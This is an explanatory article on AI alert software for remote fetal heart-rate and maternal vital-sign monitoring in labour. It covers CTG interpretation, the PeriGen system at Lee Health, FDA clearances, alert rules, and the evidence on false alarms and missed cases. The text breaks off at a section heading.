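# AI early-warning alerts in remote fetal and maternal monitoring: clinician oversight and the evidence on preventing complications

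## What is monitored in pregnancy and labour, and who watches

Remote fetal and maternal monitoring sends measurements from a pregnant or labouring woman and her baby to clinicians who are not in the room. In hospital, these are mainly the baby's heart rate, the mother's contractions and her vital signs (blood pressure, pulse, temperature). At home, they are mostly blood pressure. Many of these systems now include software, usually sold as artificial intelligence (AI), that issues an alert when the readings meet a set rule or a model's risk estimate passes a threshold. The alerts are meant to bring a clinician sooner to a woman or baby in trouble.

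Lee Health, a hospital system in south-west Florida, opened a service of this kind in September 2025. Becker's Hospital Review's *Florida system launches AI-powered birth center* describes a central command centre where nurses follow women in labour and receive alerts from the software. *Gulf Coast News* (2025), by the software's vendor, PeriGen, summarises a local television segment in which Jen Campbell, who directs obstetrical services at Lee Health, explained the first steps. When a woman arrives, she goes on the fetal monitor and has her vital signs taken, and the readings appear on the command centre's screen. Lee Health's hospitals handled 8,302 deliveries in 2024 (Gulfshore Business, 2025).

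Digital Watch's *AI-driven remote fetal monitoring launched by Lee Health* reports that nurses "remain in control" and gain what the health system calls a "second set of eyes". Lee Health said much the same before the remote monitoring hub existed. In its *New Technology at Cape Coral Hospital Family Birth Suites Delivers Safer Childbirths*, the nurse educator Sara Harris says an earlier AI monitoring system "doesn't replace our providers' expertise". On its AI policy page, Lee Health promises tools that complement clinical judgement and a governance committee that evaluates and monitors every AI project. The change in 2025 was therefore mainly the hub, a room staffed by nurses who have no bedside patients of their own, rather than the software. None of these statements gives a response time for an alert or a rule for what happens when the remote nurse and the bedside nurse disagree.

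### Three settings

In the oldest arrangement, a bank of screens at the nurses' station on the labour ward shows the recordings from every room, which often appear on physicians' phones as well. The nurses, midwives and physicians who are physically caring for the woman watch the recordings. If something looks wrong, they can walk in, check that the sensor has not slipped, feel the woman's abdomen and ask her how she is.

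In a remote monitoring hub, one group of nurses does some of the monitoring for several hospitals from off site and telephones the bedside team when a recording worries them. Such hubs are still uncommon. The University of Maryland's was only the fourth in the United States when it opened in 2024, according to The Daily Record's *University of Maryland Medical System* (2025). PeriGen's *AI in Labor and Delivery*, a vendor's account, contrasts these hubs with telemetry centres, where technicians watch every patient's signal. In an obstetric hub, experienced obstetric nurses use the software to identify women with worrying trends and concentrate on them. PeriGen supplies the software and guidance, but the hospital still has to do the monitoring. The remote nurse has time to study the recordings but cannot physically examine the woman or change her treatment herself.

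At home, the woman takes her own readings, typically with a blood pressure cuff, and sends them through a phone or connected device, perhaps once or twice a day. Nobody watches continuously. A clinician may have hours to respond, whereas there may be only minutes if a baby is in difficulty during labour. If a reading is bad, the woman has to travel or call for help. Evidence from one of these settings therefore applies poorly to another.

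### The baby's heart rate

The fetal record comes from cardiotocography (CTG), which Americans usually call electronic fetal monitoring. Two belts go round the mother's abdomen. One holds a Doppler ultrasound sensor that detects the baby's heartbeat, and the other records the length and spacing of contractions. Once the waters have broken, a clinician can instead attach a small spiral electrode to the baby's scalp for a more reliable heart-rate signal. Press accounts of the Lee Health hub list temperature, blood pressure and pulse for "mothers and babies", but before birth the belts can measure only the baby's heart rate, not its temperature or blood pressure.

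Nearly 90% of women in labour in the United States have this monitoring, according to *Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* (2025), the current guideline of the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG). Clinicians have no routine way to measure whether the baby's brain is getting enough oxygen during labour, so they look for signs in the heart rate. The brain continually speeds and slows the heart through the nervous system, and a lack of oxygen disturbs that control. Each contraction briefly reduces the flow of oxygen through the placenta. Most babies tolerate this for hours, but a baby with less in reserve may not.

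A reader of the tracing starts with the baseline, the average heart rate over ten minutes, excluding temporary rises and dips. The normal range is 110 to 160 beats per minute. Variability is the irregular fluctuation around that baseline. A range of 6 to 25 beats per minute is moderate, which is normal, while 5 or fewer is minimal and a flat line means variability is absent. Accelerations are abrupt rises in heart rate and are a good sign. From the 32nd week of pregnancy, a rise counts as an acceleration if it reaches at least 15 beats per minute above the baseline and lasts at least 15 seconds.

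Decelerations are dips in the fetal heart rate, which clinicians interpret mainly by their shape and timing. An early deceleration is gradual, reaches its lowest point at the contraction's peak, and is compatible with a normal tracing. A late deceleration is also gradual but reaches its lowest point after the peak, which points to a placenta that is not delivering enough oxygen. A variable deceleration drops abruptly and often reflects pressure on the umbilical cord. Any deceleration that lasts between two and ten minutes counts as prolonged. More than five contractions in ten minutes, averaged over half an hour, is too many because the baby has too little time to recover between them.

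American clinicians then sort the whole tracing into one of three categories. A Category I tracing is normal, with a normal baseline, moderate variability, and no late or variable decelerations. It strongly predicts that the baby's blood chemistry is normal at that moment, and it needs only routine care. A Category III tracing is abnormal. It shows either a smooth, wave-like (sinusoidal) pattern or absent variability together with recurrent late decelerations, recurrent variable decelerations, or a slow baseline. The team should act at once, for example by turning the mother on her side, treating low blood pressure, or stopping oxytocin (a drug that strengthens contractions), and should deliver the baby quickly if the tracing does not recover. Fewer than 1% of tracings are Category III.

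Category II covers every tracing that fits neither Category I nor Category III, which includes nearly all tracings near the end of labour. *Evaluation of 3-tier and 5-tier FHR pattern classifications using umbilical blood pH* graded the last hour before birth in ten-minute segments. Category II made up 44.5% of the first segment and 98.1% of the last, and Category III never exceeded 0.1%. Software that issued an alert at every departure from Category I would therefore alert for almost every woman about to give birth. Waiting for Category III would not work either, because in a small case–control study that ACOG cites, Category III tracings identified only 12% of the 24 acidaemic babies.

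Most of the clinical judgement concerns Category II tracings. ACOG lists features that raise the risk in this category: absent variability, prolonged minimal variability without an explanation, an unexplained rise in the baseline, recurrent late or variable decelerations, and more than one prolonged deceleration. Moderate variability and accelerations lower the risk. ACOG sets no time limit on watching a Category II tracing. How long to watch depends on how labour is progressing and how close the woman is to giving birth, which a remote nurse may know less well than the bedside team.

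Experienced clinicians also disagree about what they see in the tracings. Devoe (2025), in *Generational Leaps in Intrapartum Fetal Surveillance*, points out that American hospitals adopted the three categories almost universally without the usual rigorous studies of whether they improved outcomes. When the mother is pushing, her pulse can rise into the baby's range, and the ultrasound sensor sometimes picks it up instead of the baby's. ACOG describes one study of this stage of labour in which heart rate accelerations coincided with contractions 12% of the time on external sensors but only 4% of the time on scalp electrodes. The difference suggests that clinicians may have been mistaking the mother's heart rate for the baby's about 8% of the time.

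### The mother's vital signs

Clinicians monitor the mother in large part to detect three complications, pre-eclampsia, haemorrhage and sepsis. Pre-eclampsia is a disorder of the second half of pregnancy and the weeks after birth in which blood pressure rises to 140/90 or more and organs such as the kidneys, liver or brain come under strain. It can lead to seizures or a stroke, and a sustained reading of 160/110 is an emergency. Haemorrhage, or heavy bleeding, usually shows first as a faster pulse. A healthy young woman can lose a lot of blood before her blood pressure falls, so a normal reading is only weak evidence that she is not bleeding heavily. Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, can show as fever or an unusually low temperature, a fast pulse and fast breathing. The published accounts of the Lee Health hub do not list breathing rate among its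 measurements.

Labour itself makes these measurements harder to interpret. Pain and effort raise pulse and blood pressure, and an epidural (pain relief through a fine tube in the back) can lower blood pressure and raise temperature. The mother's condition can also affect the fetal heart rate. A fast fetal heart rate may result from an infection in the mother, and a run of decelerations soon after an epidural may come from her low blood pressure. Software that reads only the CTG lacks the information about the mother needed to identify these causes.

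### The outcomes that count

Studies of alerts measure success in different ways. The frequencies below are rough figures for high-income countries, and they shift with the definition.

| Outcome | What it is | Rough frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Neonatal acidaemia | Abnormally acidic blood in the newborn, a sign of too little oxygen during labour; studies set the cut-off anywhere from pH 7.20 down to 7.00 in blood from the umbilical cord | Under 1 in 100 births at the strictest cut-off, several times more at pH 7.10 |
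| Low Apgar score | A score from 0 to 10 for the newborn's breathing, pulse, muscle tone, reflexes and colour; below 7 at five minutes is the usual mark of concern | 1 or 2 in 100 births |
| Hypoxic-ischaemic encephalopathy (HIE) | Brain injury in a newborn from lack of oxygen and blood flow | 1 to 3 in 1,000 births |
| Stillbirth | Death of the baby before birth, counted from 20 weeks in the United States and from 24 in the United Kingdom | About 1 in 175 US births, mostly before labour begins |
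| Neonatal unit admission | Transfer of the newborn to intensive or special care | About 1 in 10 US births |
| Caesarean birth | Delivery through a cut in the abdomen and womb | About 1 in 3 US births |
| Severe maternal morbidity | Life-threatening complications such as massive bleeding, stroke or organ failure | About 1 in 100 US births, more if every transfusion counts |

Staff treat moderate or severe HIE by cooling the baby to about 33.5°C for three days, starting within six hours of birth, which improves the chance of survival without disability. Some studies therefore use the number of babies cooled as a stand-in for the number with HIE.

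The most important outcomes are rare. At the rates above, a system the size of Lee Health would expect between 8 and 25 babies with HIE a year. If a new hub prevented a third of those cases, the drop would be hard to distinguish from normal variation between years. Researchers therefore use more common measures, but each has a weakness. Most babies with mild acidaemia do well. Admission to a neonatal unit depends on prematurity and local practice as much as on events in labour. Caesarean birth burdens the mother but can rescue the baby, so a lower rate is an improvement only if babies fare no worse.

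### What CTG itself achieves

An alert computed from a CTG cannot contain more information about the baby than the CTG does. It may flag a pattern that a tired nurse has missed, but it helps only if the heart rate is a useful guide to the baby's oxygen and staff can do something useful when oxygen is low. Trials have tested how far these conditions hold by comparing continuous CTG with the older method, intermittent listening.

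In intermittent listening, a midwife or nurse counts the baby's heartbeat with a trumpet-shaped stethoscope or a handheld Doppler device, typically every 15 to 30 minutes in active labour and every 5 to 15 minutes in the second stage, when the cervix is fully open. Ostrem-Niemcewicz, Holm and Kane Low (2026), in *Intermittent Auscultation for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Surveillance*, note that this method shows the baseline heart rate and its rises and dips (decelerations), but cannot measure variability or distinguish between types of deceleration. CTG provides more detail.

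The standard summary of the evidence, Cochrane's *Continuous cardiotocography (CTG) as a form of electronic fetal monitoring (EFM)*, pools 13 trials with more than 37,000 women. All but one trial compared continuous CTG with listening to the baby's heartbeat at intervals. Continuous CTG halved seizures in newborns (risk ratio 0.50, 95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.80), but seizures affected only about one baby in 500, so this means a little over one fewer per 1,000 labours. It did not clearly reduce deaths around the time of birth (0.86, 0.59 to 1.23) or cerebral palsy, a lasting disorder of movement that can follow brain injury (1.75, 0.84 to 3.63). Caesareans rose by 63%, and births with forceps or a suction cup by 15%.

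The seizure result is the best argument for CTG, but how much it matters is unclear. Ostrem-Niemcewicz and colleagues cite a follow-up of the babies who had had seizures, which found that equal numbers in the two groups had cerebral palsy at age four. CTG also leads to more operations, and this effect is easier to see. According to ACOG, 27.3% of first caesareans in the United States follow a worrying heart rate tracing.

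None of these trials compared CTG with no monitoring at all, so they do not test whether monitoring itself helps. Deaths were rare, at about one per 300 births, and the pooled result is compatible with anything from a 41% fall in deaths with CTG to a 23% rise. Most of the trials date from before 1994, and Cochrane rated only two as high quality. In the largest, from 1985, all of the almost 13,000 women had one-to-one care throughout labour. Many wards today cannot provide this, and intermittent listening may work less well when one midwife has three women to listen to. ACOG cites an observational study of 1.7 million US births in which babies monitored by CTG were less likely to die in their first days. But the women who went without CTG may have differed in other ways, for instance by arriving too late in labour to be connected to the monitor.

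## How measurements become an alert

Before a nurse gets an alert, software has to clean the signal from the belt on the woman's abdomen, find features such as decelerations, compare them with a limit and wait to see whether the problem lasts. If it does, the software changes the colour of a screen or makes a phone buzz. An error at an early step carries through to the end, and each wait delays the alert. PeriWatch Vigilance, from PeriGen, the vendor of Lee Health's software, is a good example because it works with a hospital's existing monitors and lets the hospital set most of the limits.

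### From the sensor to the screen

Vigilance, which has no sensors of its own, takes its data from the hospital's central monitoring system and electronic medical record, according to PeriGen's product page *PeriWatch Vigilance*. An earlier PeriGen brochure, also titled *PeriWatch Vigilance* (2023), adds that staff type nothing into the software. That saves work, but a blood pressure that a nurse takes at 3:00 and charts at 3:20 may reach the software 20 minutes late.

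The heart-rate signal needs cleaning first. A Doppler sensor can miss every other beat, which turns a healthy 140 beats per minute into an alarming 70. It can also count each beat twice, pick up the mother's pulse or lose the baby's signal. For *CleanCTG*, Wong, Albert and Davis Jones (2025) had clinicians mark such faults in 10,190 minutes of recordings. About a quarter of the minutes contained a gap and 6.6% contained the mother's heart rate, while halving and doubling together affected well under 1%. The study drew on an Oxford archive of recordings made before labour. The figures may well be higher during labour, when women move more and belts slip.

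Older programs mostly draw a straight line across a gap and leave other faults alone. CleanCTG looks for faults in each minute, using the surrounding ten minutes as context, then applies a different repair to each kind. It doubles a halved heart rate, halves a doubled one and estimates the heart rate for other faults. It found 83% of the faulty minutes and correctly passed 94% of the clean ones. Wong and colleagues then fed 933 repaired hour-long recordings to Dawes-Redman, an established program for reading CTGs before labour. The median time to a verdict fell by a third, and the share of normal recordings that the program passed as normal rose from 80.7% to 82.7%. However, the estimates replace heartbeats that were never recorded, so a smooth estimate could hide a real deceleration.

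PeriGen's newest algorithm, described in a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clearance summary of January 2025, takes in at least four heart-rate values a second. Neural networks suited to sequences classify stretches as baseline, acceleration or deceleration, and a separate method finds the contractions. The algorithm labels stretches with missing tracing as uninterpretable. The software then summarises the results over 15 or 30 minutes.

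The hospital next decides which features count toward an alert and how long they must last. Two hospitals in Denver that tried Vigilance for six months in 2021 used combinations of changed variability, recurrent decelerations and too-frequent contractions. The software flagged a tracing once such a pattern had lasted 30 minutes.

The half-hour delay is deliberate. AHRQ PSNet, the US government's patient-safety website, describes the same technique in general hospital monitoring, where the alarm sounds only some time after a reading crosses its limit, so that brief disturbances don't set it off. But a real problem also has to last half an hour before it triggers an alert. An alert after thirty minutes would be useless if the umbilical cord slipped out ahead of the baby and the baby's heart rate collapsed, so a ward also needs immediate alarms for a very slow or very fast heart rate, which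 ordinary fetal monitors already provide.

Vigilance shows its results on a board that lists every woman at one or more hospitals, colour-coded by urgency. PeriGen's *PeriWatch Vigilance Flyer* (2026) describes a choice of three or five tiers for grading the tracings. Nearly all tracings fall into Category II near birth, so a three-colour display would give almost every woman the middle colour, whereas five-tier schemes split that group. *Predicting Intrapartum Acidemia* (Varisco, Steyde and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-tier scheme from 2007 that sorts 134 patterns into colours from green to red by risk of acidaemia.

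Alerts can also appear in the medical record, as pop-ups on workstations or in a mobile app. An add-on sends text messages and automatically escalates persistent problems to more senior staff. The sample scheme in PeriGen's *LaborWatch* starts with the charge nurse, then goes to the nurse manager and on-call obstetrician, then to the nursing and medical directors, and finally to the director of the whole service. Each hospital can change these levels.

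### What the FDA has cleared

The FDA has cleared parts of this chain for narrow uses. The original heart-rate software dates from February 2005, according to Innolitics, a company that republishes FDA records. The software's stated use was to mark the baseline, accelerations and decelerations from 36 weeks of pregnancy, as an aid to qualified clinicians. AccessGUDID's *PeriWatch Vigilance Cues* (2022), an entry in the US device registry, lists the same use for the module inside Vigilance.

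A second module plots how far the cervix has opened against a reference group of women who gave birth vaginally. Innolitics' *K052715* lists its clearance date as December 2005. The module accounts for previous births, contraction frequency and whether the woman has an epidural, and applies to a single baby lying head down.

The January 2025 clearance covers PeriCALM Patterns 3.0, a new version of the heart-rate software that extends use down to 32 weeks and adds labels for contractions. According to PeriGen's product page, Vigilance itself still covers only 36 weeks onwards, with the extension due in a later version. The FDA also warned that clinicians should not base decisions solely on the software's labels or summaries, and should inspect the tracing and consider the rest of the clinical information. A clinician who disagrees with a label can delete it.

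PeriGen had to show that the new version was substantially equivalent to the old one, but did not have to show that it improved outcomes for babies. The test used 70 tracings, 40 from term pregnancies and 30 from earlier in pregnancy. Three experts decided by majority what each tracing contained, and the study compared that answer with the labels given by the software and by a group of obstetricians. To pass a measure, the software could be worse than the obstetricians by no more than a set margin, which was 15% for accelerations and decelerations. It passed all 16 measures. This is decent evidence that the software can find a deceleration about as well as an obstetrician can, but the test did not measure how often an alert built from those decelerations identifies a baby in trouble.

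The hospital sets the alert rule. PeriGen says Vigilance notifies clinicians when vital signs, heart-rate patterns or labour progress exceed "hospital-defined safety limits". The stated uses of the cleared heart-rate modules do not mention alert limits, persistence times, maternal vital signs or variability, although PeriGen's 2023 brochure lists variability among the module's measurements and the Denver rule relied on it. Two hospitals using the same cleared software can therefore get quite different alerts for the same woman.

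### Limits for the mother

Rules for the mother are simpler, because a pulse or a blood pressure is already a number. In 2014 the National Partnership for Maternal Safety, a group of American professional organisations, proposed one such set of rules, the Maternal Early Warning Criteria. Meeting any one of the criteria is enough to call a clinician to the bedside promptly.

| Measurement | Triggers if below | Triggers if above |
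|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure (the upper number), mmHg | 90 | 160 |
| Diastolic blood pressure (the lower number), mmHg | – | 100 |
| Pulse, beats per minute | 50 | 120 |
| Breaths per minute | 10 | 30 |
| Oxygen saturation, breathing room air at sea level | 95% | – |
| Urine, ml per hour for at least two hours | 35 | – |

Two further criteria are not numerical. One is agitation, confusion or unresponsiveness. The other is a persistent headache or shortness of breath in a woman with pre-eclampsia. Software can act on these only if somebody at the bedside notices and records them. Temperature is not on the list, so a fever with no other abnormal reading would not trigger an alert. A hospital that wanted to use fever as a warning sign of sepsis would have to add its own temperature limit.

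### One labour, minute by minute

An invented case shows how the two sets of rules work. A woman is in labour at 39 weeks. Her hospital has set the fetal alert to trigger when, for 30 minutes, variability is 5 beats or fewer and late decelerations follow at least half of her contractions. Short gaps in the signal do not pause the 30-minute count. The maternal alert uses the 2014 criteria. A nurse takes the woman's vital signs every 15 minutes, and the software issues an alert only if an abnormal reading recurs five minutes later.

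| Minute | Baby's tracing | Fetal rule | Mother | Maternal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline 140, variability 12, no decelerations | Clock off | Pulse 98, blood pressure 118/72 | Within limits |
| 10 | Late decelerations begin, variability 10 | Clock off, because variability is normal | No new reading | – |
| 15 | Unchanged | Clock off | Pulse 108, blood pressure 112/70 | Within limits |
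| 18 | Variability falls to 4 | Clock starts | No new reading | – |
| 30 | Unchanged | 12 minutes | Pulse 119, blood pressure 104/64 | Within limits |
| 36 | Belt slips, two minutes lost | Clock keeps running | No new reading | – |
| 45 | Unchanged | 27 minutes | Pulse 124, blood pressure 98/60 | Pulse too high, repeat due |
| 48 | Unchanged | 30 minutes: alert | No new reading | – |
| 50 | Unchanged | Alert continues | Pulse 127, blood pressure 96/58 | Pulse still too high: alert |

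The first alert comes 38 minutes after the decelerations began. If the hospital had set the software to restart the timer after every gap in the signal, the slipped belt would have delayed the fetal alert until minute 68. Hospitals can easily overlook this choice when setting up the software.

By minute 30 the mother's pulse had risen by 21 beats per minute and her systolic pressure had fallen by 14 mmHg, but neither had crossed its limit. An experienced midwife who saw those changes alongside the late decelerations might already have suspected hidden bleeding behind the placenta. These rules cannot detect that pattern because they check each fetal or maternal measurement only against its own limit. Shorter waits and tighter limits would trigger alerts earlier, but would also trigger more alerts for women and babies who are well.

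### Rules, copied experts and birth outcomes

Vendors call most of this software AI, but it matters whether the software was trained on data and, if so, which data.

Some systems apply fixed rules to extracted features. INFANT, a British system that shows colour-coded alerts, uses more than 400 rules, according to *Challenges of Developing Robust AI for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* (O'Sullivan, Considine and colleagues, 2021). A clinician can find out exactly why a rule fired, which is an advantage. But Devoe points out that such systems perform poorly in situations that no rule adequately covers, which are not rare in labour. They also depend on the features being extracted correctly. O'Sullivan and colleagues report that in early tests of another system, Omniview-SisPorto, computer and human agreed on 87% of contractions but only 68% of decelerations.

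Other models are trained to reproduce expert readings. The largest recent example is *Automated interpretation of cardiotocography using deep learning in a nationwide multicenter study* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which used recordings from 22,522 deliveries at 14 hospitals in South Korea. Two obstetricians at each hospital labelled every five-minute segment as normal or abnormal, and a senior colleague settled disagreements. On deliveries set aside from the 11 hospitals that supplied the training data, the model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.880. AUC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen abnormal segment above a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. At three hospitals not used in training, the model's AUC was between 0.862 and 0.895.

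This is a good result, and it is encouraging that performance dropped only slightly at new hospitals. The data came from stored images of tracings, which gave only one heart-rate value every two seconds, so better data might improve the result. Nobody has yet tested the model during live labours.

GE HealthCare, which makes fetal monitors, used a different standard to evaluate a research model that combines deep learning with clinical rules. In its paper *Evaluating AI approaches for fetal heart rate interpretation*, an expert panel judged whether the model's and clinicians' readings of 800 American tracings were acceptable. The model stayed within the permitted 15-point margin on four of five measures, but not on the length of contractions. The panel accepted only 69.2% of the clinicians' baseline readings and 43.0% of their counts of contraction frequency, so a model could match these clinicians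 and still often be wrong.

Vigilance combines the two approaches, using AI mostly for the labelling. A neural network labels the features, and the software generates alerts by applying the hospital's fixed limits to those labels. The FDA test used expert readings as the standard for the labels.

A model that copies experts is a "second evaluator with similar instructions", as an earlier review quoted by O'Sullivan and colleagues puts it. It does not tire and applies the same standard at any hour, which is useful on a busy ward. But it is trained to recognise what experts call abnormal rather than which babies are short of oxygen, and the two differ widely. O'Sullivan and colleagues describe a public Czech collection of 552 recordings in which three experts labelled 115 as pathological. Only 44 of the babies had a cord-blood pH below 7.05. Even if the experts had caught all 44, at least 71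 of the tracings they labelled pathological would have come from babies at or above that cut-off, and a model that copied the experts perfectly would repeat those 71 labels.

The Korean data support the same conclusion. Babies with abnormal segments averaged a five-minute Apgar score of 8.7, against 8.9 for the rest, and 46.6% of them went to intensive care, against 43.2%. The difference was larger in the share who needed a breathing tube, at 10.5% against 5.9%. So the experts' labels are related to how babies fare, but only weakly.

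Alternatively, developers can train a model on birth outcomes and let it find whatever patterns predict them. Devoe rates a deep-learning model by McCoy and colleagues, which predicts cord-blood pH from the last 30 minutes before birth, as the most accurate so far. O'Sullivan and colleagues list another, a neural network that had an AUC of 0.73 on data from 324 births, and Park and colleagues compare their own model with DeepCTG 1.0, which looks for lack of oxygen and had an AUC of 0.74. These AUCs are lower than the Korean model's, but predicting a baby's blood chemistry is much harder than predicting what an obstetrician would write on the chart.

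Training on outcomes is also difficult, partly because serious outcomes are rare. O'Sullivan and colleagues calculate that collecting 100 cases of HIE would require more than 30,000 births, even at the high end of its usual frequency. Researchers therefore use more common outcomes as substitutes. In *Predicting Fetal Acidemia Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Breda, Joshi and colleagues (2026) counted a baby as distressed if its pH was below 7.2 or its one-minute Apgar score was below 7. They tested the network on only 50 births. Half of the babies were distressed, a far higher share than on a real ward.

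The labels are also crude. A single pH value labels hours of tracing, though the trouble may have begun ten minutes before birth. Babies rescued by a timely caesarean are recorded as healthy, so a model may learn that their dangerous tracings were harmless. And a model built on the last 30 minutes before birth depends on knowing when birth will happen, which nobody knows during labour. *PRISM-CTG* (2026) pre-trains a general model on the signals in unlabelled recordings. This could ease the shortage of labelled data, but predicting brain injury still requires data from babies whose outcome is known.

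### Whether the heart rate carries enough information

Some obstetricians think better software will not help much, because an alert can be no more informative than the heart rate behind it. If two babies have the same tracing and only one is short of oxygen, no analysis of the tracing can show which one. In *The Limits of Electronic Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring*, Clark, Hamilton and colleagues (2017) credit monitoring with largely eliminating unexpected deaths in labour, but find no proof that it prevents brain injury from lack of oxygen. O'Sullivan and colleagues add that human readers could see no sign of low oxygen on the CTGs of some babies with HIE.

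A model may find signs in the tracing that human readers miss. O'Sullivan and colleagues cite one trained on more than 35,000 births that identified 50% of babies with acidaemia or severe complications, against 31% in ordinary practice, with about the same rate of false positives. So the tracing holds information that clinicians are not using. But the model still missed half of these babies, and it is hard to know how many of them any program could have found. The signal probably limits detection to a rate somewhat above what clinicians now achieve.

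Devoe and colleagues developed the Fetal Reserve Index, a score that combines the fetal heart rate tracing and contraction frequency with risk factors in the mother, the baby and the pregnancy. In their retrospective study of 50 children with cerebral palsy, the score flagged every case, while Category III tracings identified 44%. In a later study, though, about a quarter of women whose babies were fine also reached the score's red zone.

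The US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) is funding new sensors and tests through a four-year, $90.7 million programme called Making Obstetrics Care Smart. The programme's manager, the obstetrician Kate Arnold, calls fetal heart rate monitoring "woefully insufficient". The agency named eight teams in June 2026. Three are working on tests that would show, when a woman arrives in labour, whether her placenta is likely to cope. The University of California San Diego and the Wyss Institute are looking for markers in blood or other samples, and the University of North Carolina at Charlotte is building a wearable ultrasound device.

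The other five are working on a wireless monitor that would track heart rate and contractions and add two new fetal sensors. Carnegie Mellon University and the company Wavelet Medical want to record the baby's brain activity, and Carnegie Mellon would also use light-based sensing. Tulane University plans to measure oxygen in the placenta and baby with light and sound, and the University of New South Wales will use ultrasound to follow blood flow to the womb during contractions. Columbia University is building a belt and an ear-worn sensor that separate the mother's signals from the baby's. Columbia Engineering's *Columbia University to Lead ARPA-H-Funded Effort to Transform Childbirth* (2026) reports a first award of up to $5 million, which includes a small feasibility study. Starting in June 2027, the agency plans to test ways to combine the new signals into one result, according to Health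 Data Management's *ARPA-H plans to start combining new fetal monitoring signals in June 2027* (2026).

ARPA-H's case for the programme overstates the problem in at least one place. ARPA-H says that 134,000 American babies a year are born at term with severe lack of oxygen, and that nearly a quarter of them die or have neurological complications. Those deaths and complications would affect about 9 in every 1,000 births, several times the usual rate of HIE. Clinicians need a better signal even if that figure is too high, but a better signal may not be enough. Clinicians in the US have already tried a sensor that measured the baby's oxygen directly. In a large randomised trial that Devoe describes, babies did no better when clinicians could see the readings than when the readings were hidden, and US hospitals stopped using the sensor.

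## False alarms and missed cases

Alert software can raise a false alarm about a healthy woman or baby, or miss one who is in trouble. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that get an alert, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that get none. A nurse who has just received an alert needs to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are true.

These figures can be far apart. In an invented example, 20 babies in 10,000 labours suffer the harm the software is meant to detect, which is about the usual rate of HIE, and the software has a sensitivity of 80%.

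| | Specificity 90% | Specificity 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed babies with an alert | 16 | 16 |
| Harmed babies missed | 4 | 4 |
| Healthy babies with an alert | 998 | about 100 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 1.6% | about 14% |

Even at a specificity of 99%, most alerts are false because healthy babies outnumber harmed ones by 499 to 1. Better sensitivity would hardly help. If the software caught all 20 harmed babies at a specificity of 90%, only 2% of its alerts would be true. At the original settings, 99.96% of babies without an alert would be healthy, compared with 99.8% if a broken device never issued an alert.

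The table is also based on one decision per labour, whereas real software keeps checking. If the software made a new decision every half hour for 12 hours, with 99% specificity for each decision and independent errors, about 21% of healthy labours would have at least one false alarm. Real errors cluster in the same women, so the true figure would be lower, but specificity can still be much higher per tracing than over a whole shift.

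### Alerts that only look false

An alert can be correct even if it needs no action or the baby is born healthy. A baby may be short of oxygen two minutes before birth, when the midwife is already delivering and doesn't need to do anything more. In another case, the nurse stops the oxytocin after an alert, the heart rate recovers, and the baby is born an hour later with normal blood results. The alert may have prevented harm, but on the chart this baby looks the same as one who was never in danger.

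This distorts audits. Suppose staff rescue 10 of the 16 babies in the example. An auditor who compares alerts with outcomes will count 6 true alerts and 1,008 false ones, so the predictive value falls from 1.6% to 0.6%. Sensitivity also seems to fall, from 80% to 60%, because 6 of the 10 babies who still come to harm had alerts. A hospital whose staff ignored every alert would score better. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and count every alert followed by a healthy baby as a rescue.

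In *Association of Intrapartum Cardiotocography Findings with Umbilical Arterial Blood Gas Parameters*, Çetinkaya Demir and Orhaner (2026) report 162 caesareans performed because of a worrying tracing at a Turkish teaching hospital. Only 12 of the babies had a cord-blood pH below 7.20, a predictive value of 7.4%. The operation may have prevented acidaemia in some of the other 150, but the data cannot show how many. Most were probably never in danger, since the extra caesareans in the trials of continuous CTG seem to have helped few babies.

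A fairer audit would have reviewers read the tracing up to the moment of the alert, without knowing the outcome, and would record what staff did next and when. A hospital can also run new software for a few months with its alerts hidden from staff. But clinicians will still see the tracing and act on it, so some correct alerts will be counted as false alarms because staff prevented the harm.

### How well tracings predict acidaemia

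A sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% would be generous for fetal monitoring. The main difficulty is Category II, the indeterminate grade, which can include up to 85% of tracings in daily practice, according to Varisco and colleagues. In *The Cumulative Impact of Category II Tracings Throughout Labor on Neonatal Lactate*, Raghuraman, Frolova and colleagues (2026) used the grades that bedside nurses charted every half hour for 4,191 women on one unit. The women spent an average of 42% of labour in Category II. More time in Category II was associated with raised lactate in the cord blood, a sign of low oxygen, but the odds rose by only 0.9% with each extra percentage point. By that figure, a woman who spent 60% of her labour in Category II would have odds about 43% higher than one who spent 20%. This is a real difference between groups, but it is far too small to identify which babies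 are in trouble.

A baby whose tracing is graded normal can still have a low pH. Varisco and colleagues describe a study by Bruno and colleagues in which 42 of 4,274 babies had a pH of 7.10 or below, and 13 of those 42 had a Category I (normal) tracing in the half hour before birth. Software that issued an alert at every departure from Category I could still have missed almost a third of the 42.

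Statistical models do somewhat better than the categories, but not well enough to act on alone. In the same review, Cahill and colleagues combined the total area of the decelerations (a single figure reflecting their depth, length and number) with facts about the labour. Their model identified 73.5% of 149 acidaemic babies among 8,580 births, with a specificity of 67.2%, and 4% of the babies it flagged were acidaemic. Adding a fast baseline heart rate to the model raised that share to 5%, with about 760 fewer false alarms but about 11 more acidaemic babies missed.

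Predicting brain injury is even harder. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring Fails to Detect Brain Injury, Study Finds* (2014) describes a study that compared heart rate tracings from the last hour of labour in 39 babies with hypoxic-ischaemic encephalopathy (HIE) and 78 without. The tracings differed somewhat, but not enough to tell an injured baby from a healthy one.

Some published predictive values are much higher, such as the figure of around 30% for CTG in *Impact of missing electronic fetal monitoring signals on perinatal asphyxia* (Karmakar, Mendis and colleagues, 2025). Much of the variation is probably due to differences in how studies define the harm and how common it is among the women studied. In the Turkish data, diabetes from before pregnancy multiplied the odds of a pH below 7.20 by about 12 and pre-eclampsia by about 5, though both estimates are very imprecise.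 A hub that monitors both a referral hospital with many high-risk women and a small hospital that sends such women elsewhere should therefore expect the same software to have a higher predictive value at the referral hospital.

### Readers and rulebooks that disagree

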